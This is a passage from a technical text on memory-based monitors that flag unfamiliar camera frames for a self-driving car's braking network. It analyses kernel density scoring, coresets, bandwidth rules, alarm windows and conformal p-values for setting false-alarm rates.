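This is the density one would get by moving every training example onto its nearest memory. Write m(i) for the memory nearest to sᵢ. Moving sᵢ to m(i) changes its distance from x by at most D(sᵢ, m(i)), by the triangle inequality. If the kernel's slope is never steeper than L/h, the contribution of sᵢ changes by at most L/h times that distance. Averaging over all n examples gives

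|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (L/h) × (1/n) Σ D(sᵢ, m(i)) = (L/h) × Cost(M)/n.

So the density at any x changes by at most L times the average distance to the nearest memory, divided by h. That average is the medoid cost divided by n, so every accepted swap lowers the limit. *Improved Coresets for Kernel Density Estimates* (Phillips and Tai, 2017) describes the same argument with fixed grid points instead of memories.

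The Epanechnikov kernel, 1 − (D/h)², is steepest at its edge, where the slope is 2/h in magnitude, so L is 2. With an average distance of 0.05 and h = 0.5, the density changes by at most 2 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.2, compared with a kernel peak of 1. For a Gaussian kernel, L is about 0.61 and the limit is 0.06. The covering step alone guarantees only that the average distance is below d. With d = 0.2 and the same h, the Epanechnikov limit would be 0.8, which is so close to the kernel's peak that it guarantees almost nothing.

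The actual error is usually much smaller than this limit. Suppose one memory at 0 represents three examples, at −0.075, 0 and 0.075, so that the average distance is again 0.05. At x = 0.3 the full estimate is 0.625 and the single memory gives 0.64. The error is 0.015, about a thirteenth of the limit, because the errors from the two outer examples almost cancel. The error can get close to the limit only if x is near the edge of the kernels and the examples all lie on the same side of their memory.

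A detector can also tolerate some error in the density. The engineer sets the threshold α using the scores that the memories produce, so an error that affects all inputs equally does not affect detection.

However, the limit assumes weights that are shares of the whole training set. Yang and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues, use only the few nearest memories and rescale their weights to add up to 1. This gives a different function of x, which the calculation does not cover.

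### What the theory of coresets offers

A *coreset* for a kernel density estimate is a subset of the data whose estimate differs from the full one by at most ε at every x. Computer scientists have studied how small a coreset can be.

Phillips and Tai analyse *kernel herding*, which builds the subset by repeatedly adding the example at which the subset's density falls furthest below the full density. They prove that 2/ε² examples are enough to keep the error within ε for Gaussian and many similar kernels, regardless of data set size, number of dimensions or bandwidth. By this formula, 145 examples guarantee an error of at most 0.12, and 36 guarantee 0.24. Guaranteeing 0.05 would take 800 examples.

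Choosing at random is not much worse in theory. *New Bounds for Kernel Sums via Fast Spherical Embeddings* (2026) uses the result that a uniform random sample of a size proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² achieves error ε everywhere with probability 1 − δ. The paper that introduced herding, *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2012), claimed an error that shrinks as 1/T for T chosen examples, compared with 1/√T for random ones. But the 1/T rate includes a constant that depends on the data and can be very large. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) still lists herding among the methods that work well in practice but are not guaranteed to beat random choice.

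In *Near-Optimal Coresets of Kernel Density Estimates*, Phillips and Tai (2018) show that some data sets with at least about 1/ε² dimensions need on the order of 1/ε² examples, whatever method is used to choose them. For ε = 0.1, this applies from about 100 dimensions, and a camera image has many times more. With fewer dimensions, smaller coresets are possible. For p dimensions, they prove that about (√p/ε)√log(1/ε) examples are enough. Their method colours every example red or blue so that the two colours have nearly equal density everywhere, throws one colour away, and repeats with the examples that remain.

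A practical relative of this method, called kernel thinning, can reduce N examples to about √N with an error of order 1/√N, leaving aside logarithmic factors. For 4,488 images that would be 67 memories with an error of order 0.015, compared with 0.12 for 67 random ones. (These are rates without their constants, so the real figures could differ several-fold.)

Thinning has become much faster. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) uses a version whose running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data, and *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (2026) uses similar coresets to compress the attention computation in neural networks. *Weighted quantization using MMD* (2025) treats thinning's restriction to actual data points as a limitation and proposes moving the representatives freely to get a better fit. However, the restriction is useful for a monitor that has to show people its stored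 examples.

Weighting the stored examples can also improve the fit. The reduced set density estimator of Mark Girolami and Chao He (2003) chooses weights for all the examples by minimising the integrated squared error of the density estimate. Many of the weights are exactly zero, and the remaining examples become the kernel centres. Cruz Cortés and Scott (2015), in *Sparse Approximation of a Kernel Mean*, choose the centres first and then solve a small system of equations for the best weights. An engineer could solve for the weights of a set of medoids in the same way, instead of using their counts, but the weights would no longer have an obvious meaning.

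Cruz Cortés and Scott also come closest to a theory of the covering step. They bound the error using the largest distance from any training example to its nearest centre, and reduce that bound by repeatedly adding the furthest example as a new centre. For a given number of centres, this makes the largest distance at most twice the smallest possible. Random selection offers no such guarantee, as *LUMIN* (2026) points out, but it doesn't require computing distances. In a test on cell measurements from 37 cancer patients, Cruz Cortés and Scott kept at most 3√n of each patient's n measurements as centres. Comparing the patients' densities took 7 minutes instead of 2.2 hours and gave much the same results. The same rule would allow 200 centres for the 4,488 braking images, not far from the 145 that Yang and colleagues used.

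Little of this theory applies directly to the car. Most of it requires *positive definite* kernels, and Kim and Scott (2011), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, note that this excludes kernels that drop to zero at a finite distance, such as the Epanechnikov kernel. The guarantees also concern absolute error, which matters most where the density is low, and a detector has to make its decisions there.

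### Rare scenes and mistakes in the training data

If eight of the 4,488 training frames show a level crossing and no other frame looks like them, the eight together contribute at most 8/4,488, or about 0.002, to the full density at the crossing. A coreset with an error of 0.1 could leave out all eight and still meet its guarantee. The covering step would store one of them, but a later swap might remove it.

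Even with every frame stored, almost any useful threshold on the full density would flag the crossing. That may be the right result, since the braking network's training data included few crossings. But if tests show the network handles crossings well, the alarm is false. The 2024 version of the monitor would not raise this alarm as long as one crossing frame remained among the memories, because it ignores the counts and uses only the distance to the nearest memory.

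The same tolerance is dangerous when the training data contain a mistake. Suppose a training set of cars includes a single frame with a cyclist by mistake. If that frame is more than d from everything else, the covering step will store it. Under the nearest-memory rule, later frames that closely resemble it would then count as familiar, although one example is hardly enough to train the network on cyclists. If stored frames are weighted by their share of the data, the cyclist frame would add only 0.0002 to the density. Weighting by counts therefore protects against contamination for the same reason that it penalises rare scenes.

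Researchers in factory inspection have measured this conflict. Many of their detectors build on PatchCore, which selects small image patches for wide coverage from products assumed to have no defects, and stores their features. *TailedCore* (2025) found that this selection favours both patches from rare product types and patches from defective items. An earlier remedy, SoftPatch, discards the 15% of patches that look most like outliers before the selection. On data with rare product types, it discarded most of the patches from those types. Its successor, *SoftPatch+* (2024), also filters before the selection, then gives less weight to the doubtful patches that remain.

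*What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that cutting the contamination of the stored set to nearly zero, while keeping its size fixed, improved detection in all 12 comparisons. But when the amount of data retained varied, the cleanest stored set did not give the best detection, probably because strict filtering also removes unusual but normal patches.

Statisticians have tried to make the density estimate itself robust. Kim and Scott drew 200 points from a mixture of Gaussians and added 20 points scattered at random. The ordinary estimate changed markedly in regions of low density. Their robust version, which gives less weight to outlying points, changed much less. It relies on the assumption that bad data are few, spread out and far from the good data. The level-crossing frames are also few and far from the rest, so the robust estimate would give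 them less weight too.

*Robust Kernel Density Estimation with Median-of-Means principle* (2020) proposes an estimator that needs no advance knowledge of the outliers. It splits the data into blocks, estimates the density from each block and takes the median. But a scene that appears in fewer than half of the blocks gets a density close to zero, even if it is legitimate.

No rule based on distances and counts can tell a rare scene from a mistake if both are equally isolated, so a person has to check. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) has people correct PatchCore's stored set without retraining the network, and finds that how sparsely the set samples a product category predicts where the corrections help. Its stored sets hold between 470 and 3,065 patch features, which people can't interpret without tracing them back to an image. Checking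 145 whole street scenes is easier. A person could review them in a few minutes, starting with the memories that represent the fewest examples, then delete the cyclist and keep the level crossing.

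## Kernel, bandwidth and the weighted density estimate

With the memories stored, the monitor still has to turn a new frame's distances to them into a single score. Yang and colleagues find the k memories nearest to the frame x and compute

f(x) = Σ wⱼ K( D(x, mⱼ) / h ), where wⱼ = qⱼ / Σ qᵢ

Both sums run over the k nearest memories, and qⱼ is again the size of mⱼ's cluster. The weight wⱼ is therefore the fraction of the examples represented by these k memories that belong to mⱼ's cluster.

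If all k memories lie within h of the frame, the Epanechnikov kernel turns the formula into

f(x) = 1 − (Σ wⱼ D(x, mⱼ)²) / h².

In that case, a threshold on the density is equivalent to a threshold on the weighted average of the squared distances to the k memories, where memories of larger clusters get more weight.

### When a single memory decides

With k = 1 there is only one weight, and it equals 1 however many examples the memory represents. The score is then 1 − (D/h)², where D is the distance to the nearest memory, and it falls below the threshold α exactly when

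D > h√(1 − α).

For h = 0.5 and α = 0.96, the monitor flags every frame more than 0.1 from its nearest memory. It would flag the same frames with h = 1 and α = 0.99. Any other kernel that decreases with distance would also give a single cut-off distance, so with k = 1 the method thresholds the distance to the nearest memory and doesn't really estimate density.

Yang and colleagues switched to D itself in 2024. Whether this changed the ranking of frames depends on the k they used in 2022. The 2022 article gives α, d, W and τ for its experiments but not k or h, so anyone repeating the tests has to look for those in the published code.

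The thresholds suggest that either k was 1 or h was much wider than the gaps between memories. On the braking data, α was 0.92 with 145 memories and 0.78 with 36. Suppose k was 2 and a frame exactly matched one memory, but the second-nearest memory lay beyond h. The frame's score would then be only the matching memory's share of the pair's examples, which is below 0.92 whenever the second memory holds more than 8% of them. A monitor with these settings would flag many familiar frames, but the actual monitor raised no false alarms in 26 normal runs with α at 0.92.

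With k = 1, the two thresholds correspond to cut-off distances of 0.28h and 0.47h. If h was 1, both would be somewhat above the covering distances of 0.2 and 0.3, as sensible cut-offs would be. So it is quite possible that the 2022 experiments never used the cluster sizes. In that case, the two versions would rank single frames identically and differ only in their rules for raising an alarm.

### What the cluster sizes add

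The difference between density and distance appears once k is larger than 1. Suppose three memories, A, B and C, stand for 900, 90 and 10 training examples, and h is 0.5. A new frame lies 0.1 from C, 0.6 from B and 0.8 from A. Only C is within h of the frame, and its kernel contributes 1 − (0.1/0.5)² = 0.96. If the weights are normalized over all three memories, C's weight is 10/1,000 and the score is 0.0096. With k = 2, the weight is 10/100 and the score is 0.096. With k = 1, the weight is 1 and the score is 0.96.

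The table compares this frame with a second one, which is 0.4 from A and more than 0.5 from the other two memories. B is the nearer of those two.

| Memories used | Frame 0.1 from C | Frame 0.4 from A |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0096 | 0.324 |
| k = 2 | 0.096 | 0.327 |
| k = 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The first frame is more familiar by nearest-memory distance because it closely resembles a training example, but less familiar by density because the training set contains so little of that kind. With all three memories in the weights, even a frame 0.49 from A would count as more familiar than the frame 0.1 from C.

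The density also reflects how often a scene occurs, so it can cause a false alarm on a rare scene that the network handles well, as with the level crossing. If C is such a scene, the frame near it causes a false alarm at any threshold above 0.0096 (or 0.096 with k = 2).

The counts are also a rough measure of frequency, because they count frames, and frames from one drive are not independent. A car that waits one minute at a red light records 1,200 nearly identical images at 20 frames per second, so the memory for that scene gets a weight of 1,200 even though the car met the scene once. The 4,488 braking images come from only 33 runs, an average of 136 per run. A scene that occurred in one run could easily outweigh a scene that occurred briefly in ten. Counting the runs in which a scene appears would better indicate how varied the training images of it were.

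Rescaling the weights to the k nearest memories can also make the score jump when the image barely changes. In the example with k = 2, memory B is too far away to add to the sum, but its 90 examples still count in the denominator. Suppose A were also about 0.6 from the frame. A tiny change in the image could then make A the second-nearest memory instead of B, and the score would fall from 0.096 to 0.0105 even though the distance to C hardly changed. On video, if the threshold were between those two scores, the monitor could flicker between familiar and unfamiliar on a nearly static scene.

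The effect can also go the other way. If the second-nearest memory also stood for ten examples, C's weight would be one half and the score 0.48. With a small k, the formula penalises a rare scene only if a common scene is among its nearest memories. The formula therefore measures local rarity, and a single global threshold α is poorly suited to it.

Qin and colleagues compare the density at x with the densities at nearby kernel centres instead of using a global threshold, because a value that is suspicious in a crowded region may be ordinary in a sparse one. In the example with k = 2, the density at C is 0.1. If A is the nearest other memory to B and more than h away, the density at B is 90/990, or 0.091. The frame's density of 0.096 lies between the two, so it is not unusual by this comparison. Yang and colleagues kept the weighted sum but left out the comparison, which would have protected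 rare scenes.

### Epanechnikov or Gaussian

Yang and colleagues chose the Epanechnikov kernel because it cuts off at h, whereas statisticians usually justify it by its mean squared error, which is the smallest of any kernel's in large samples. A Gaussian kernel needs only about 5% more data to match that error.

The cut-off matters more. With a Gaussian kernel and the same h of 0.5, the frame near C scores 0.30 when the weights cover all three memories, compared with 0.0096 before. Most of that (0.25) comes from A, which is 0.8 away and looks nothing like the frame, but is so common that the tail of its kernel outweighs everything else. A monitor for cars should not accept support from a memory that is common but unlike the frame.

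But this comparison is misleading because the Gaussian is much wider at the same h. In one dimension, a Gaussian with h = 0.22 has the same standard deviation as an Epanechnikov kernel with h = 0.5. The Gaussian scores then become 0.013, 0.12 and 0.90, close to the Epanechnikov scores of 0.0096, 0.096 and 0.96, so the kernel's shape matters little here once the widths match.

A Gaussian kernel can rank distant inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but the Epanechnikov kernel cannot. With the Epanechnikov kernel and h = 0.5, two frames at 0.6 and 1.2 from their nearest memory both score 0, so the scores don't show which is stranger. This is harmless for a simple alarm, which flags both. But if h is so small that normal frames also score 0, no threshold can separate them from the unfamiliar ones. These ties also lower the AUROC, which counts each tied pair as half a success.

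In practice even the Gaussian kernel reaches zero, because a computer using ordinary single-precision numbers rounds it down at about 14 bandwidths. The usual remedy is to work with the negative logarithm of the density. If one memory dominates the sum, this is approximately

−log f(x) ≈ D²/(2h²) − log w,

where w is that memory's weight. The formula also gives the rate at which the detector trades frequency against distance. A memory with 90 times fewer examples adds log 90, or 4.5, to the score. For h = 0.22, that is the difference between lying 0.1 from C and lying about 0.67 from A.

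*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, scores each input by −log(p + ε), where p is the estimated density and the small constant ε prevents the logarithm of zero when p rounds to zero. The constant also caps the score. With a kernel that peaks at 1 and ε = 10⁻¹², for example, the score can't exceed 27.6, and inputs more than about seven or eight bandwidths from every stored example get almost the same score. Adding up the kernels in logarithmic form from the start avoids both the rounding and the cap.

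### Choosing the bandwidth

A small bandwidth h makes the estimate fit random variation in the sample, and a large h spreads density into regions with no data. For n examples in d dimensions, the squared bias from this spreading scales as h⁴ and the variance scales as 1/(nhᵈ), so their sum is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)).

Bernard Silverman's rule of thumb supplies the constant by assuming that the data are Gaussian. In one dimension it is h = 1.06σn^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the data. Scott's rule, which *MOOD* (2026) uses in a benchmark of detectors for materials science, multiplies the standard deviation by n^(−1/(d+4)) in d dimensions, which gives the same exponent when d = 1. Both rules aim to make the density estimate accurate overall, but a detector needs accuracy in the low-density outer regions, which contribute very little to the overall error.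 A bandwidth chosen by these rules may therefore not suit detection.

Qin and colleagues describe their rule as the rule of thumb applied to weighted centres, but it is not the same:

h = 1.06σk^(−1/(d+1))

The sample size is now k, the number of nearest centres, and σ is their weighted standard deviation. The exponent is also different. For k = 100 and three measured quantities, the formula gives 0.34σ, where the usual exponent would give 0.55σ. (Their formula for the mean, on which σ depends, also divides by k although the weights already add up to 1. Anyone who implements it should leave that division out.)

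Because σ comes from the centres near x, every input gets its own bandwidth. *Bandwidth selection for kernel estimation in mixed multi-dimensional spaces* (2007) calls this a balloon estimator and argues that a fixed bandwidth is often a poor choice, since a variable one can follow the local character of the data. The drawback for a detector is that the bandwidth is largest where the centres are far apart, which is where an unfamiliar input is likely to be. A wide kernel with a fixed peak gives such an input a higher density estimate than a narrow one would. A properly scaled kernel gets lower as it gets wider, which offsets this effect, but the scaling depends on the number of dimensions, and the right number for images is unknown.

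None of these rules suits the memory monitor well, since they need coordinates with a standard deviation and the SSIM distance doesn't provide any. A rule that uses only distances is easier to carry over. Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Modelling physiological deterioration in post-operative patient vital-sign data*, used one from Bishop. They had 1,100 sets of five vital signs from recovering surgical patients, each sign rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the whole data set. For each of the 1,100 points they took the mean distance to its ten nearest neighbours, and they set the width of a Gaussian kernel to the average of these means. (The text mentions squared distances, but the formula uses plain ones.)

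This rule gives wide kernels. For 1,100 points from five independent standard Gaussians, it would give a width of roughly 1, compared with about 0.43 from Silverman's rule in five dimensions. A smoother estimate is less likely to flag a normal patient who falls into a small gap between stored patients, but it also blurs the boundary between normal and abnormal. An engineer could apply the rule to the braking memories by averaging each memory's distances to the ten others nearest it. The covering step leaves memories at least d apart, so before any swaps the kernels would always be wide enough to span the gaps between them.

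Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, choose the bandwidth specifically for finding anomalies. If the data points are joined in order of distance, closest first, until they form one connected group, each merger of two separate groups happens at a particular distance. An earlier version of the algorithm sorted these distances, found the largest jump between consecutive ones, and used the value just below the jump as the bandwidth. The idea is that normal points join early and anomalies late.

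This rule can fail when there is more than one anomaly. Suppose the data are 21 points at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, with an outlier at 46. The merging distances are twenty 1s and a 26, so the rule picks 1. A second outlier at 106 adds a merging distance of 60. The largest jump is now from 26 to 60, so the rule picks 26, and the wider kernels make the first outlier harder to detect. Hyndman and colleagues now use a high quantile of the merging distances instead, and the 90% quantile in this example is still 1. They also prove that with such a quantile the estimate converges to the true density for a wide range of distributions, which they consider unlikely for the old rule when the data have heavy tails. An engineer could compute merging distances for images, since this requires only a distance function, but the proof would not apply because it assumes ordinary coordinates.

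The remaining option is to try several values of h on data held back from training. If only normal data is available, one can choose the h that makes the held-back examples most probable. This works badly with the Epanechnikov kernel, because a single held-back example farther than h from every stored example has density 0, which makes the joint probability of the held-back set 0. h must therefore be larger than the distance from the most isolated held-back example to its nearest stored example. A Gaussian kernel reduces this problem.

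With examples of faults as well, one can tune for detection directly. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which deals with attacks on systems such as industrial controllers, chose its bandwidth by balancing performance on training data and on new data. At each alarm threshold, a larger bandwidth meant fewer false alarms and slower detection, and eventually the detector could no longer tell the normal density from the density under attack. But a bandwidth tuned on known attacks suits those attacks, and a monitor for cars exists mainly for surprises. (With k = 1 the whole problem goes away, because only the product h√(1 − α) matters and there is one number to choose.)

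### Why many dimensions hurt

Scott's rule scales the bandwidth with the number of examples raised to the power −1/(d+4), so extra data narrows the kernels less as the dimension d grows. With 4,488 examples, the bandwidth is 0.39 standard deviations in five dimensions but 0.98 in 500, where the kernels are about as wide as the data and more examples barely narrow them. Halving the bandwidth while keeping as many examples under each kernel takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is 8 times as much in three dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much in 51. *OOD-RL-Bench* adds that the method also requires a lot of computation in high dimensions unless someone first selects or compresses the features.

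*Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) shows that when the number of dimensions and the logarithm of the number of examples grow together, the estimate's behavior changes abruptly at a critical bandwidth. Above that bandwidth, many examples contribute to the sum and the estimate behaves like an average. Below it, a few of the nearest examples supply almost the whole sum, so the estimate depends heavily on which examples were sampled.

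Biroli and Mézard's illustration has 164 points from a Gaussian in 51 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The squared distance from a typical point x to the others averages about 102, with a standard deviation of 17.5. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 3, a data point whose squared distance is one standard deviation below average gets 2.6 times the weight of an average one. Many points then contribute to the estimate, but the kernels are three times as wide as the data, too wide to resolve any structure. With h = 0.9, which is close to the value that minimises the mean squared error, the same data point gets about 49,000 times the weight of an average one. By their formulas, the estimate at h = 0.9 effectively depends on about two of the 164 points.

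In this example the critical bandwidth is about 1.37, so the best bandwidth lies well below it. They find the same when they judge the estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure better suited to many dimensions. Below the critical bandwidth, the log density depends, to a first approximation, only on the distance to the nearest example. A well-tuned density estimate in many dimensions therefore becomes a nearest-neighbour detector, whatever k the engineer chose. Cluster size also has less influence. A ninetyfold difference in size changes the log density by 4.5, while one standard deviation in squared distance changes it by 10.8 in the example with h = 0.9.

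How far this applies to the car is uncertain. A camera frame has many thousands of pixels, but the effect depends on the number of ways the frames vary. The drop from 145 memories to 36 suggested that the braking data vary in only three or four ways, few enough for a density estimate over 145 centres to be meaningful. Real roads vary in many more ways than one simulated road with one car on it, so on real roads the method would behave more like nearest-neighbour distance, even if the engineers kept the density formula. Erdil and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the density of one feature channel at a time, but their method misses unusual combinations of channels.

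### A score, not a probability density

A probability density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs. Hyndman and colleagues list the standard conditions under which a kernel estimate converges to the true density, and one is that each kernel integrates to 1. In ordinary coordinates, a single constant normalizes every kernel of width h, because such a kernel covers the same volume wherever it is centered.

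With the SSIM distance, no single constant can normalise the kernels on all memories, because equal kernels can cover unequal amounts of the space of images. For example, blank windows differ only in brightness, and the distance between two of them depends only on the ratio of their brightnesses, ignoring the stabilising constants. A window within 0.2 of a given one can have anything from 75% to 133% of its brightness. That range is 37.5 to 66.7 around a memory with brightness 50, and 112.5 to 200, three times as wide, around a memory with brightness 150.

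In a true density, the kernel on the bright memory would have to be a third as high as the one on the dark memory. The monitor gives both the same height, so it tolerates larger changes of brightness in bright scenes than in dark ones. This may be acceptable, because human vision also responds more to relative than to absolute changes in brightness. But the difference in tolerance comes from the distance function and does not reflect how common bright scenes were in the training data. For whole images, the volumes also depend on contrast and texture, and nobody has calculated them.

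Rescaling the weights makes the score even less like a density. In the three-memory example, the estimate over all memories makes the frame near A about 34 times as probable as the frame near C. With k = 2, the same data and kernel give a ratio of 3.4.

The score can still separate familiar frames from unfamiliar ones, but the threshold value has no meaning on its own. Setting α to 0.05 doesn't produce one false alarm in 20 frames, and a threshold of 0.92 on one memory set isn't necessarily stricter than 0.78 on another. To measure how often a given α raises a false alarm, an engineer has to score normal frames that weren't used to choose the memories.

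## Setting the threshold and raising an alarm

The 2022 monitor raises an alarm when at least τ of the last W frames have a density below α. For the braking system, Yang and colleagues set τ to 5 and W to 5 or 10. For the racing car's laser scans, they set W to 40 and used a τ between 11 and 17.

The monitor uses a window because a camera produces so many frames. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 72,000 frames in an hour of normal driving and every flag raised an alarm, there would be 720 false alarms, or one every five seconds.

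Requiring several flags removes most of these false alarms but delays the real ones. The table shows this trade-off for a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames and correctly flags 70% of unfamiliar ones, assuming frames are flagged independently.

| Flags required | Time between false alarms | Average delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 0.07 s | 1 m |
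| 5 of the last 10 | 575 hours | 0.36 s | 5 m |
| 5 of the last 5 | 139,000 hours | 0.82 s | 11 m |

Five of ten seems the better choice, since it warns the car 6 metres sooner and still raises a false alarm only once every 575 hours. In the heavy-rain tests, lengthening the window from 5 frames to 10 also shortened the average delay without adding false alarms.

The figures in the middle column are far too optimistic, though, because errors on video come in bursts. A frame that looks odd because of a low sun will be followed by another odd frame 50 milliseconds later. If the 720 wrong flags arrive in bursts of 20, each lasting a second, there are 36 bursts an hour, and each sets off the alarm under either window rule. A window helps against isolated errors, such as a single corrupted frame, but does very little against an odd-looking stretch of road.

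It is hard to tell from the tests how often the real monitor raises false alarms. With 145 memories, it raised none in 26 normal runs, but those runs add up to only about three minutes of driving, if they were as long as the training runs. A monitor that averaged one false alarm a minute would still have a 5% chance of raising none in that time. With 36 memories, the monitor raised one false alarm, which would correspond to about 20 an hour.

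### Where the threshold comes from

Yang and colleagues reported some of the best-performing settings from their trials, which makes the results look slightly better than they should and doesn't show how to choose the threshold α for another car. The obvious method is to score normal frames that weren't used to choose the memories, then set α so that it flags an acceptable share of them. With 1,000 such frames, a 1% false-alarm rate puts α near the tenth-lowest density. A 0.1% rate puts it near the lowest, so a single odd frame determines the threshold.

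A common shortcut uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Pimentel and colleagues scored patients by the negative log density, z = −log f(x), and set the threshold at the mean of z over normal patients plus three standard deviations. If z had a bell-shaped distribution, normal data would exceed this threshold 0.13% of the time. But z is usually lopsided. If the data themselves are Gaussian in five dimensions, as many as the vital signs in that study, z is a constant plus half a chi-squared variable with five degrees of freedom, and it exceeds the threshold 1.3% of the time. At a camera's frame rate that is the difference between 97 wrong flags an hour and about 920. (For a distribution of any shape, the only guarantee is that the rate is at most 10%.)

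Neither approach reaches the error rates needed in a car. If frames are independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm in an hour below 1% means flagging at most about one normal frame in 7.2 million. Collecting that many frames would take 100 hours and yield only about one such false alarm.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions, can be used to extrapolate. It traditionally concerns the largest values of a single quantity. When normal inputs are of several kinds, an input can also be abnormal because it lies in the gap between two clusters, so a novelty detector applies the theory to the density, which is low in the gaps as well as at the edges. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level roughly follow an exponential curve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 normal frames have z above 10, by 0.5 on average. The chance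 of exceeding 10 + y is then about 0.01 × exp(−y/0.5), or one in 7.2 million at a threshold of 15.6.

This extrapolation is weak because it depends on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed. If the tail is slightly heavier than exponential (a generalized Pareto distribution with shape 0.1 and the same average excess), the threshold should be 19.3. A monitor using 15.6 would then wrongly flag an input in about one hour in five instead of one in a hundred. Ten exceedances are far too few to tell the two tails apart. The Epanechnikov kernel leaves no tail to extrapolate because it cuts off at h.

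### Conformal p-values

In 2024 Yang and colleagues replaced the threshold on the score with ranks. They took the memories from 40% of the normal runs and drew m = 1,000 frames at random from the other 60% as a *calibration set*. Splitting by run matters because frames from the runs that supplied the memories would lie unusually close to those memories.

The score of a frame is D, its distance to the nearest memory. Its *conformal p-value* is

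p(x) = (1 + number of calibration frames with a distance of at least D(x)) / (m + 1).

For example, suppose nine calibration frames have distances 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.19. If a new frame has distance 0.13, two of the calibration distances are at least as large, so p is 3/10. If the new frame has distance 0.25, none are, so p is 1/10, and it would still be 1/10 at 0.9. With 1,000 calibration frames, the smallest possible p is 1/1,001.

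Suppose the new frame and the calibration frames are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Then the new frame is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 ranks. Ten of these ranks give a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a normal frame gets such a p-value with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%.

This argument makes no assumption about the score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that it applies to almost any detector, however opaque. The 2022 density would have worked equally well, with low values counted as unusual, so the false-alarm guarantee is no reason to prefer distance to density.

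### Combining the p-values in a window

The monitor still needs one decision for a window of n frames. Yang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the p-values,

p̊ = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ),

and raise the alarm if it is below a critical value ξ. The rule comes from *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, a 2019 paper by the statistician Daniel Wilson.

For a normal frame, 1/p exceeds x with probability about 1/x. Sums of such heavy-tailed quantities are large mostly because one term is enormous. The average of n of them therefore exceeds x when a single term exceeds nx, and with n terms the chance of that is about n × 1/(nx) = 1/x. So a small harmonic mean is itself almost a p-value. The exact correction uses the Landau distribution, with density

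f(x) = (1/πσ) ∫ exp(−t(x − μ)/σ − (2/π) t log t) sin(2t) dt,

where t runs from 0 to infinity, μ = log n + 0.874 and σ = π/2. The engineer picks a target ε for the false-alarm rate per window and finds the ξ for which the area beyond 1/ξ equals ε. For n = 6 and ε = 0.01, the settings in most of the braking tests, ξ is about 0.0094.

Earlier detectors often used Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that they are independent. Two other standard rules are Bonferroni's and Simes's. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by n, the number of p-values. Simes's rule multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by n/i, for each i from 1 to n, and takes the smallest result. The table gives the combined p-value for three windows of six frames. Bold marks an alarm at a 1% target.

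| p-values in the window | Fisher | Harmonic mean | Bonferroni | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1/1,001, five of 0.5 | 0.054 | **0.0059** | **0.0060** | **0.0060** |
| Six of 0.008 | **< 0.0001** | **0.008** | 0.048 | **0.008** |
| Six of 0.1 | **0.006** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The bottom row shows why Fisher's method is wrong for video. The method assumes the frames are independent, in which case six that each fall in the strangest tenth of normal frames would be good evidence of a change. But six nearly identical frames are effectively one observation repeated, and one normal frame in ten is that strange. If the frames were exact copies, Fisher's method with a 1% target would raise a false alarm in 11% of normal windows. The harmonic mean of six identical p-values is that same p-value, so its false alarm rate would be 0.94%.

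In the top row, one frame farther from the memories than all 1,000 calibration frames sets off the alarm however ordinary the other five are, because its reciprocal of 1,001 exceeds the total of 638 that an alarm requires. Yang and colleagues say that waiting for a complete window avoids over-sensitivity to one frame. Waiting does delay the first alarm in a run, but with this calibration set and target, one such frame is still enough to trigger an alarm in any window of up to nine frames. The crude 2022 rule always needed five. The sensitivity of short windows to a single frame may partly explain why false alarms in the 2024 tests became rarer as the window grew.

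### Are the frames exchangeable?

Yang and colleagues prove that a normal window raises a false alarm with probability at most ε. The proof assumes that the new frame and the calibration frames are drawn independently from one distribution. Picking the calibration frames at random doesn't satisfy this assumption, because they all come from about 20 runs and the new frame comes from another run.

In the extreme case, all frames within a run have the same distance to their nearest memory, and only the runs differ. With 20 calibration runs, a new run has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of having the largest distance. Every frame in it then gets the smallest possible p-value, and the alarm sounds throughout. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore nearly five times the 1% target. Adding calibration runs would lower it, but lowering the target to 0.2% or drawing more frames from the same 20 runs would leave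 it at 4.8%.

Real runs also vary within themselves, so the braking data should behave better than this. Yang and colleagues tested the guarantee by randomly splitting the normal runs into calibration and test runs ten times, with targets from 1% to 20%. On average, the share of falsely flagged windows stayed below the target. This is useful evidence that the method works across runs from one simulator under one set of conditions, but it can't show what happens on a real road, where a car's journeys are not drawn at random. For example, a commuter whose route includes an odd-looking tunnel would get the same false alarm on every trip.

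One could instead calibrate on whole runs, scoring each by its most anomalous window and comparing a new run's score with those of the calibration runs. If the runs are exchangeable, this bounds the false-alarm rate per run without assuming anything about the frames within each run. However, a 1% target requires at least 99 calibration runs, three times as many as the whole braking data set contains.

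### One calibration set is not the average

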